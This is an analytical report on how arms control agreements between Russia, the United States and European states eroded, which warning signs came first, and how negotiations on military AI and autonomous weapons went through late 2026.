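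New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). At first the halt seemed harmless, because the pandemic was a reasonable explanation and the parties extended the treaty while inspections were stopped. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russian participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies opposed it in Ukraine. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Michael Albertson, an American arms control specialist, calls what remained "a hollow shell" (*New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, 2026).

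A lack of talks is more informative when a treaty has a fixed term. If a treaty has no end date, a year without negotiations may simply mean that the members are satisfied. After 2021, each year without negotiations between Russia and the United States left less time to agree on a replacement. The previous treaty had taken about a year to negotiate, when relations between the two governments were much better.

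### Which signs came early

The table shows when each type of sign first appeared publicly in each agreement. The lead time depends on which event counts as the end, so the fourth column names that event. For the Vienna Document, which has never formally ended, that event is Russia's suspension. The CFE rows cover only the formal withdrawal.

| Agreement | Type of sign | First public appearance | Counted to | Lead time |
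|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Complaint about the terms | February 2007: Putin objects that other countries may build such missiles | US exit, August 2019 | 12½ years |
| INF | Non-compliance | July 2014: US finding against Russia | US exit, August 2019 | 5 years |
| INF | Public threat to leave | October 2018: Trump's announcement | US exit, August 2019 | Over 9 months |
| Open Skies | Disputed compliance | By 2014: limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia | US exit, November 2020 | About 6 years |
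| Open Skies | Notice of withdrawal | May 2020: US notice | US exit, November 2020 | 6 months |
| Open Skies | Exit of a major member | November 2020: the United States leaves | Russian exit, December 2021 | 13 months |
| Vienna Document | Use of an exception | 2013: large exercises without notice | Russian suspension, January 2022 | About 9 years |
| Vienna Document | Stalled update and issue linkage | November 2016: Russia refuses to reissue the text | Russian suspension, January 2022 | 5 years |
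| Vienna Document | Absence from meetings | February 2021: senior Russian delegates miss a seminar | Russian suspension, January 2022 | 11 months |
| Vienna Document | Unanswered request | April 2021: Ukraine asks about troops on its border | Russian suspension, January 2022 | 9 months |
| Vienna Document | Refused inspection | January 2022: Russia turns Latvia's team away | Russian suspension, January 2022 | None |
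| CFE | Suspension | December 2007: Russia stops applying the treaty | Russian exit, November 2023 | Almost 16 years |
| CFE | Absence from meetings | March 2015: Russia leaves the consultative group | Russian exit, November 2023 | Over 8 years |
| CFE | Legal preparation | May 2023: Putin turns to parliament | Russian exit, November 2023 | 6 months |
| New START | Halted inspections | 2020: visits stop in the pandemic | Russian suspension, February 2023 | About 3 years |
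| New START | Fixed expiry date | February 2021: five-year extension | Expiry, February 2026 | 5 years |

Complaints about the terms, disputed compliance and blocked updates generally came five years or more before the break. Absences and unanswered requests under the Vienna Document came within a year of it, and the refused inspection coincided with it. This fits Kühn's view that a grievance comes before open refusal. The early signs were also the hardest to interpret. No one could tell from Putin's complaint in 2007 which country would leave the INF Treaty or when.

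The CFE and New START entries fit this pattern less well. Inspections under New START stopped three years before the suspension, and Russia left the CFE consultative group more than eight years before it left the treaty. The CFE lead time is long only because Russia's formal exit came so late. To predict when the treaty would stop constraining Russia, the warning would have had to come before 2007.

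The United States was the first to withdraw from both the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, in each case after accusing Russia of cheating. Breaches were an early sign in these cases, but forecasters also had to consider how long the accuser would tolerate them, which could change with an election. The United States found Russia in violation of the INF Treaty in 2014 under one president and announced its withdrawal in 2018 under another.

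### What outsiders could no longer see

The agreements had provided different kinds of information. Annual CFE data listed each country's heavy weapons by unit. Under the Vienna Document, states carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012. Every Open Skies member could obtain the treaty's photographs, including members with no satellites of their own. New START inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried.

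Most of this disappeared within sixteen years. Russia withheld its detailed CFE data from 2007, though it still gave overall totals as a gesture of goodwill. New START inspections stopped in 2020, Open Skies flights over Russia in 2021, and Vienna Document inspections in Russia in 2022. Each loss seemed tolerable while an alternative remained, such as Vienna Document inspections in place of CFE inspections, but each left fewer alternatives when the next loss came.

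*Up in arms*, a commentary from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues that this damaged the West's understanding of Russia before 2022. Commercial satellites and other open sources showed the build-up around Ukraine, but the preceding years "remain a blur". Someone who has watched a brigade for ten years may notice when it stores more ammunition than usual, but a photograph taken in one tense week can't show that change. The commentary adds that Western governments disagreed about what they saw. The United States and Britain were convinced that Russia would attack, but Germany thought it might be pressing for concessions.

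Better data probably would not have settled this disagreement. Both camps knew roughly how many troops Russia had near Ukraine but differed over what it intended to do with them, which inspectors cannot observe. Shared evidence might still have helped. ECFR notes that findings from treaty bodies gave governments a legitimate basis for accusing a violator and for defending their response in public. Allies and voters are less likely to trust a claim that comes only from one country's intelligence service.

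The loss of data also makes the warning signs less reliable. A refused inspection is a warning sign only while someone is still asking to inspect. After December 2007, outsiders could not reliably check whether Russia kept within its CFE limits, so the number of proven violations might have fallen without any improvement in behaviour, even as the regime failed. It would be wise to treat a sudden lack of reports as a bad sign until someone explains it.

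Based on New START's last years, Albertson recommends that a new treaty between the United States and Russia concentrate on inspections and information instead of numerical limits. This would restore the means of seeing trouble early. But Russia abandoned inspections first and said it would keep to the limits for longer, so inspections may be harder to negotiate than limits.

### Why the warnings brought no repair

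Governments had argued in public for years about nearly every sign in the table, but they treated the signs mainly as proof of the other side's guilt. At the CFE conference of June 2023, Ryabkov said that if the treaty ceased to be in force, "the entire blame" would lie with the United States and its allies. Albertson puts much of the blame on Russia and China, which he says rejected American offers of restraint on missile defence and other matters they had complained about. Each side will wait for the other to repair the damage if it thinks the other caused it.

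An earlier dispute shows that a technical problem can have an easy solution. According to ECFR, Russia modified a single-warhead missile in 2007 to carry several warheads, which the START treaty of the 1990s did not permit, and presented it as a new type called the RS-24. Both governments wanted to keep START, and the United States agreed that Russia would paint the new launchers red so that inspectors could tell them from the old ones. The length of flights over Kaliningrad was hardly a more difficult problem, but by 2020 the American government no longer valued Open Skies enough to keep arguing about it.

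The agreements had also become less useful, so there was less reason to repair them. Graef argues that they were built to confirm the military balance of the 1990s and to help create a European order acceptable to everyone, including Russia. Their value fell when that order did not emerge. They became less relevant still because the parties could not agree to update them for new technology. After 2022 several governments, including Russia, Ukraine and some NATO members near the fighting, saw openness as a danger, since publishing the location of brigades can help an enemy in wartime.

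By February 2022 it was probably too late for repair. Russia was preparing an attack and gained from keeping its plans hidden, so no improvement to the Vienna Document would have persuaded it to answer Ukraine's question. A warning could still help other governments prepare or send weapons, but repair needed to happen much earlier, when the signs were ambiguous and fixing the problem meant conceding something to a government that might not deserve it.

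In autumn 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the nuclear balance, such as building up its missile defences. Trump called the idea good but never formally replied, according to a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report (Fakti.bg, *Reuters*, 2026). He wanted an agreement that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China refused, and Russia wanted British and French weapons counted too. An agreement between two countries could not deal with China's growing relative capability, but making an extension of the limits wait for a five-country agreement almost guaranteed that they would expire first.

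### What had changed by late 2026

Officials talked more after New START expired than they had in the previous years. American and Russian officials discussed the expiry in Abu Dhabi that same week, and the two armed forces agreed to restore a high-level channel closed since 2021. The United States met Russian representatives in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese ones the next day. But six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow's offer on the limits had produced no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

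On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration contained no deadline, format for negotiations or commitment to a treaty (Gulf News, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism, but China still expected the United States and Russia to cut their much larger arsenals before it would accept limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations (Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*).

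The OSCE recovered a little as an organisation in 2026. In March its members agreed on a budget after a five-year stalemate, and on 27 November they reached consensus on the next year's budget, as the OSCE (2026) announced. In June its secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed modernising instruments such as the Vienna Document. His plan, described in Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026), would move away from equal numbers of weapons and replace the exchange of old data with a shared, up-to-date picture of military activity.

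Neither the Russian nor the American foreign minister attended the OSCE ministerial meeting in Lugano in December. News' *Russia, Belarus call on West to address 'root causes'* (2026) reports that Russia and Belarus issued a joint statement describing a crisis in conventional arms control and complaining that the main channels for military communication were "frozen". They called on NATO and EU members to begin removing the causes of the crisis. Yet the same statement rejected talks on updating the conventional arms control mechanisms, saying that the conditions for them did not exist, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026). Ten years earlier, Russia had given much the same reason for refusing to reissue the Vienna Document.

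## Whether the signs separate failing regimes from surviving ones

The European agreements show how early each sign appeared, but neither they nor Kühn's count can show how often it appears in regimes that survive. A fair test needs a larger set of regimes, chosen without regard to whether they failed. The closest substitutes are studies of international organisations, which test a few of the signs, and a thesis on conventional arms control since 1919.

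### Withdrawals and threats to withdraw

For *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives for every case of a state leaving an international organisation since 1914. They counted only treaty-based organisations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 488 exits. About a fifth were suspensions, and the other 387 were withdrawals, an average of three to four a year up to 2022.

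Their results support two of the signs. A state is more likely to leave if its preferred policies have moved away from the other members' or if its power is declining. They explain the second result by bargaining: a declining state expects to have even less influence later, so it uses its strongest threat now, while a rising state can wait. Russia, however, suspended the CFE Treaty after its economy had recovered. Perhaps a state needs to feel strong before it gives up limits on its rivals' tanks, but a single case can't establish that.

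Threats to leave are mostly false alarms, since by some calculations governments carry out only about 10% of them. In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs for the United States and dropped the threat. He did carry out his announcement that same year that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. Still, withdrawal is much more likely after a threat than it is otherwise. There are only three or four withdrawals a year among many thousands of memberships, so the chance that a given state will leave a given organisation in a given year is far below 1%.

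The evidence is less settled on whether one state's exit causes others to leave. The 2026 brief concludes that it normally does not, but a 2024 article by the same two scholars listed such contagion among the main drivers of withdrawal.

In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat. By this definition 136 died, about a quarter of the total, or an average of 0.7% a year. They estimated how a withdrawal changes the risk of death, allowing for the organisation's size, region and purpose.

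An ordinary member's withdrawal made no detectable difference to an organisation's survival. Only 13% of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's death at any later date, and only 7% of deaths came after a withdrawal.

Who leaves matters more. When a founding member left, the estimated risk that the organization would end was about five times as high, although the margin of error runs from roughly 1.4 to 20 times. Even a founder's departure may be a symptom of decline rather than a cause. Founding members left the Warsaw Pact shortly before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

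The study's most surprising result is that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. The published estimate implies that such an exit cuts the risk of death to almost zero, which is hard to believe. Estimates this extreme usually appear when no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit, leaving the model no deaths from which to estimate the risk. Five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member did eventually die. The results also depend on the method. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argued that the risk rises when a larger share of the members leaves, but the published article found no clear effect.

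This is less reassuring for arms control than it sounds. The INF Treaty and New START had two parties each, so either party could end them by leaving. The Open Skies Treaty would count as a survivor by a similar standard, although the United States and Russia have both left it. There is also weak statistical evidence that security organisations had about a 75% higher risk of death than economic ones.

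### Organisations that exist but no longer function

A study that counts only dead regimes will miss those that keep their offices but achieve little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked for such cases among 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as dead if the standard yearbook did not list it or called it inactive. For the rest, she estimated how much their members would normally trade, given the size of their economies and the distance between them. If an organisation still met but its members traded less than that, she called it a "zombie". About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

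For every organisation that died, almost four carried on without progress. If arms control is similar, formal endings show only a small part of the erosion. But the comparison is loose. Gray noted that treaties without a secretariat would need different criteria, and that a security organisation may be inactive until its members need it. Arms control also has no equivalent of expected trade, because nobody can calculate how many tanks a country would have owned without a treaty.

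Gray described how organisations typically die: members stop paying their dues and send fewer and less important delegates, until the organisation can no longer hire staff or hold useful meetings. Russia's absences from OSCE meetings before 2022 resemble this pattern. But Gray's hypotheses were about the quality and independence of an organisation's staff, so she did not test whether absences come early enough to serve as a warning. Organisations can also survive long inactivity. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 but met in full again in 2012.

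Other organisations die because of outside shocks, which Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's article *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies as a leading cause. She compiled data on organisations since 1815 and found that more than a third had died. The withdrawal study found that a quarter had, partly because it did not count an organisation as dead if another had replaced it. In that study, too, an outside shock mattered, as the First World War raised the risk of death roughly ninefold. Signs inside a regime can't predict such a shock, and at best they show which regimes are too weak to survive one.

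None of these studies tests non-compliance, issue linkage, complaints about unfairness or stalled updates, so the signs that appeared earliest in Europe have the least statistical support.

### Conventional arms control since 1919

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University (Lippert, 2025), lists 29 agreements between adversaries, counting the peace treaties after each world war as one agreement. Ten are in force and 16 are no longer valid. Of the other three, one was replaced, the CFE Treaty is suspended, and the adapted CFE Treaty never took effect.

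These labels are a poor guide to how well an agreement works. The 2008 peace plan for Georgia is listed as in force, although Russia stationed troops in Abkhazia and South Ossetia after the war. Some of the agreements listed as no longer valid probably just became unnecessary, such as the arms controls that Western European allies accepted among themselves in 1954. Half of the ten agreements in force concern a particular place, such as the Åland Islands or the Turkish Straits. Some of these have lasted a century with so little trouble that hardly anyone writes about them, which is one reason failure looks more common in the arms control literature than it is.

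Lippert studied 19 agreements using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that regularly go with an outcome. The main condition was delegation, the amount of authority states gave to a body that carries out the agreement. He scored it on nine features, including independent staff, inspections and the involvement of outside states. He concluded that delegation is sufficient but not necessary for success, and that a lack of delegation is sufficient for a lack of success. Taken literally, these findings contradict each other, because if no agreement succeeds without delegation, then delegation is necessary. The method allows exceptions, so it is safer to read the findings as tendencies. In a simpler comparison in the same thesis, he found only a weak correlation between delegation and success, with the involvement of outside states mattering most.

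Great-power rivalry did not consistently lead to failure, though pessimists about arms control often start their argument with it. Rivalry and delegation are also present from the beginning, so they might help an observer decide how worried to be when an agreement is signed, but they can't show that anything has changed since.

The thesis also shows how much the results depend on the definition of failure. Lippert judges an agreement mainly by whether the parties went to war over the issues it was meant to settle. By that standard the INF and CFE treaties were partial successes, so someone who predicted in 2005 that Russia would stop applying the CFE Treaty would be scored as only partly right, even though Russia did stop.

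### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known surviving regime is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has shown several of the signs for most of that time. It recognises five states as nuclear powers and prohibits all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and the others may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

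**Failed conferences.** Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty held ten review conferences between 1975 and 2022 but agreed on a review of the treaty at only four, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely but could not agree on a review. The count excludes the eleventh conference, scheduled for April and May 2026.

**Complaints of unfairness.** NPT members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have kept theirs. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration with the NPT. The vote was also an example of dissatisfied states taking an issue to another forum.

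**Proven breaches.** Inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and Libya admitted to one in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found in 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

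In the treaty's first 55 years, no other member announced that it was leaving. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. If lasting ten years after a sign counts as survival, the failed conferences of 1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015 were all false alarms.

Three things may explain this. Most members do not want nuclear weapons and want their neighbours to go without them, so the treaty is valuable to them even if the five never disarm. The states that cheated were not those whose support created the treaty, whereas in Europe the main violator was one of the two powers the agreements were built around. The members also delegated inspections to a permanent agency with its own staff, which fits Lippert's finding about delegation.

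The NPT may be eroding too and just not have failed yet, but a sign that appears forty or fifty years before a failure has little practical use.

### The Balkan agreement

The Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control, signed in Florence in June 1996, is a closer match for the CFE Treaty because it limits the same five types of weapon. Its parties were Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bosnia's two entities, Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which had been at war until the previous year. They set their ceilings in the ratio 5:2:2 for Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia, and destroyed more than 6,000 heavy weapons by the end of 1997.

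The agreement then survived events that closely resembled the warning signs in the CFE Treaty's history. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. Yugoslavia later became a union of Serbia and Montenegro, which split in 2006. Croatia joined NATO in 2009 and Montenegro in 2017, while Serbia stayed outside, so the alliances around the agreement shifted much as they had around the CFE Treaty. Predicting trouble for the agreement from NATO's enlargement, based on the CFE Treaty's history, would therefore have been wrong.

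Outside supervision is one explanation for its survival. The OSCE helped run the agreement for almost two decades, and international troops were in Bosnia to keep the peace. This again fits Lippert's finding, particularly the part about outside states. But the agreement continued after the OSCE handed full responsibility to the parties at the end of 2014, so supervision may have mattered most in the early years.

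Another possibility is that the parties wanted to join the European Union, NATO or both, and openly breaking a peace settlement would have hurt their chances. If so, issue linkage helped hold this regime together, whereas linkage to the Istanbul commitments helped block the adapted CFE Treaty.

The explanation least favorable to the agreement is that its limits barely constrain the parties. Their armies shrank after the wars, leaving them well below their ceilings. Russia complied with the CFE Treaty under similar conditions in the early 1990s, and problems began when the flank limits restricted deployments it wanted. The Balkan agreement may not be tested as severely until a member wants more weapons than the limits allow. All three explanations fit what happened, and one agreement is not enough to choose between them.

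### How often a warning would be right

A sign should be checked against surviving regimes as well as failed ones, because most regimes do not fail in any given decade. Suppose that 10 of 100 hypothetical regimes fail within ten years. The sign appears in 9 of those 10, but also in 36 of the 90 that survive. Of the 45 regimes that show the sign, 9 (20%) fail.

Seeing the sign doubles the estimated risk of failure from 10% to 20%. Its absence is even more informative, because only one of the 55 regimes without it fails, or about 2%. Whether a 20% risk justifies action depends on how drastic the action is. It would be a good reason to send diplomats to ask what is wrong, but not to start building the weapons the treaty prohibits.

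A second sign might help. The table adds one in two versions, again with invented numbers.

| What the observer sees | Regimes that fail | Regimes that survive | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| No first sign | 1 | 54 | 2% |
| Both signs, if they usually have separate causes | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| Both signs, if they usually appear together | 8 | 32 | 20% |

In the last row, the second sign adds no evidence because it nearly always accompanies the first. Many of the European signs were related in this way. For example, Russia stopped both sending data and admitting inspectors as a result of a single decision to suspend the CFE Treaty. A complaint about the terms and a recovery in national income are more independent of each other, so seeing both should be stronger evidence that a regime is failing.

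Changes over time may help for a similar reason. Complaints that the NPT is unfair are nearly constant, so another one is almost no evidence that the treaty is weakening. A complaint from a government that used to defend the treaty would be more informative. The same applies to failed review conferences. If the treaty's 1995 extension counts as a success, the 2015 and 2022 conferences were the first two in a row to fail.

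Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, recommends comparing an international organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. She distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Stagnation need not mean failure, because an organisation that keeps meeting also keeps its legal authority and experience, and can adapt when politics change. Her case studies show organisations moving between these states, but they do not test whether a fall in activity below an organisation's usual level predicts that it will end.

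The evidence for combinations of signs is just as limited. Lippert tested combinations of design features and rivalry, rather than of warning signs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a withdrawal was more dangerous if the state never came back, but an observer learns that only years later. The combination of an old grievance and a recovery in power comes from a single case, the CFE Treaty.

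Testing pairs of indicators properly would take many more regimes than anyone has coded so far. Kühn's thirteen indicators alone form 78 pairs, but Lippert's list has only 29 agreements.

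## Agreements on military AI, 2014 to 2026

Governments have discussed limits on military AI since 2014, mainly in three settings. None of the resulting texts caps a state's weapons or lets foreign inspectors in.

| Arrangement | What governments do | How they decide | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Draft the elements of possible rules | Consensus | Drafts, statements, reports and mandates |
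| US-led Political Declaration | Promise to follow good practice in military AI | Each government chooses whether to endorse | The text and the list of endorsers |
| REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) | Consider a new text at each summit | Each government chooses whether to endorse | The texts and the lists of endorsers |

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. The largest group, nearly 40%, had none. Others had independent verification, relied on states to report on themselves, or provided only for consultation. Wan and colleagues argue that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse once trust declines. That may be right, but their figures don't measure how long such agreements last.

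### The expert group in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

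In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Another principle is that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a state had broken the principles, because they contain no numbers, deadlines or reporting duties.

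In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group would meet for ten days a year and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), a statement by a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the mandate a long-winded way of saying that the group would keep gathering ideas.

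In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed that it work from a "rolling text", a single draft that he kept revising. In the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), agreement on each passage was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any government could reopen any passage until the last day.

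Several did so in the final session, which ended in early September 2026. The group adopted its report by consensus, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), delegates had removed mentions of the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The report also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas the earlier draft referred to international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

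Human Rights Watch helped found Stop Killer Robots and wants a treaty, so it had a reason to stress the losses. But several governments made similar complaints at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* page. Austria objected that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and Switzerland and Panama regretted the gaps in the text. The American delegate praised the same text because the group had at last agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon.

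The rolling text is an unusually good record for outsiders because they can compare successive drafts to see which safeguards were removed and when, although there is no rule yet for a state to break. The meaning of the cuts is less clear, but they may be a sign that some governments expected the text to matter, based on Fearon's argument about hard bargaining.

### The review conference of November 2026

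By the time of the review conference, most parties to the convention wanted to start negotiations. During the group's March session, the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). By September, 76 states supported negotiations, and 70 of these were parties to the convention, or about 55% of all parties.

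The consensus rule still let a few governments block negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as having done so repeatedly.

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It also promised to work constructively on a new mandate. The United States asked for several more years with more sessions, and India wanted enough time for structured deliberation. Austria argued that another mandate merely for discussion would settle nothing.

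Panama doubted that the group was worth keeping if it could not negotiate, and proposed limiting it to five days of meetings in that case. Its complaint was that the talks were achieving too little, but if the other states had accepted the proposal, an outsider might have taken the shorter meetings as a sign that governments were losing interest in autonomous weapons.

The conference opened on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on the 21st. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for these weapons but did not succeed. The parties instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

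Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. Campaigners accused the states of putting off the decision for another two years. The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one because the group must now develop the instrument itself and advise on its legal status. However, any party can still block the result in 2028.

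The rest of the conference went worse. Russian objections over procedure led the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Procedural disputes also prevented the parties from reviewing how well states were carrying out the existing convention, which disappointed Nakamitsu (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). A year earlier, the parties had skipped the general debate at their annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). An observer who counted only meetings and adopted reports would have missed these problems.

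### Votes at the General Assembly

Votes at the UN General Assembly give some idea of how many states wanted more than the consensus in Geneva allowed. Since 2023 the Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons, first in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, and then in full session. The figures below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, or only the votes in favour.

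| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

Between 2023 and 2025, support fell by 8 votes in the committee column and rose by 12 in the full Assembly column, although the same governments were voting on the same resolutions a few weeks apart. Attendance probably explains much of the difference, since small delegations miss votes. In 2024 the total rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Trends are best read within one column, and even then a change of five or ten votes may mean very little.

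Major powers also changed their positions in ways the totals don't show. The United States supported the resolution in 2023 but opposed it in December 2025, along with Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). India moved in the other direction, voting against the resolution in committee in 2023 but neither opposing it nor abstaining two years later. China abstained in both years.

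Even the change in the American vote is hard to interpret, because the resolutions had become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views. In 2024 it called for informal talks in New York, which officials from 96 countries attended the following May, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In 2025 it urged the CCW parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". For years, American diplomats in Geneva had resisted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, even while their colleagues in New York voted for the milder resolutions. The 2025 vote may therefore reflect the more demanding text as well as the change of administration.

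Support from other states held up as the resolutions became stronger. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the 2026 resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Even if every UN member outside the convention voted for it, nearly 100 parties to the convention must have too. Yet only 70 parties had backed negotiations in Geneva by early September. Some governments may have changed their minds within weeks, but it was probably easier to vote for a general appeal in New York than to ask for negotiations on a particular draft.

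Russia opposes moving the subject out of Geneva. When it explained its vote against the 2024 resolution, it accused the supporters of pursuing an unacceptable goal (Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024)). In September 2026 it called discussion in other forums counterproductive. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, but it also warned against splitting the talks between forums.

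Wan and colleagues recommend the opposite. In 2007 a group of states frustrated by vetoes in the CCW began separate talks on cluster munitions, with a deadline and the option of voting. The resulting treaty attracted 111 signatories, but not the United States, Russia or China. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons did the same, attendance and interest at the Geneva talks might fall while more states became bound by rules. An observer would then have to decide whether to judge the old forum or the wider effort to regulate these weapons.

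### The American declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, in February 2023. It covers military AI in general, including software that does not fire weapons. Endorsing governments promise, among other things, to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train the people who use these systems, test the systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to publish information on how they put these measures into practice, but each government decides what is appropriate to publish.

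One of the clearest commitments in the February version was to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped it from the revised version it released that November. After this change, the number of governments endorsing the declaration grew from about 30 to nearly 60 in a year. China and Russia were not among them.

Representatives of the endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Such meetings are useful evidence of commitment because they take continuing effort, which endorsing a text does not.

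The declaration's status under the Trump administration is unclear, since a government can abandon a political declaration without giving notice. The administration's conduct elsewhere suggests it puts little value on such agreements. In December 2025 the United States and four other states voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which 167 states supported. The resolution mainly arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva, and the United States had supported its predecessor in 2024.

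This evidence is indirect, because an administration might oppose UN talks but keep a declaration that its own diplomats wrote. It would help to know whether American officials still invite the other endorsers to meetings, and whether the Pentagon still cites the declaration in its policies. If both stopped, the declaration would have lost its sponsor, even if every state were still listed as an endorser.

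### The three REAIM summits

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in The Hague, South Korea held the second in Seoul, and Spain held the third in A Coruña. Each government chooses whether to endorse the summit texts, so no state can stop others from endorsing them. The texts are not legally binding.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
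| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | A list of 20 principles | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

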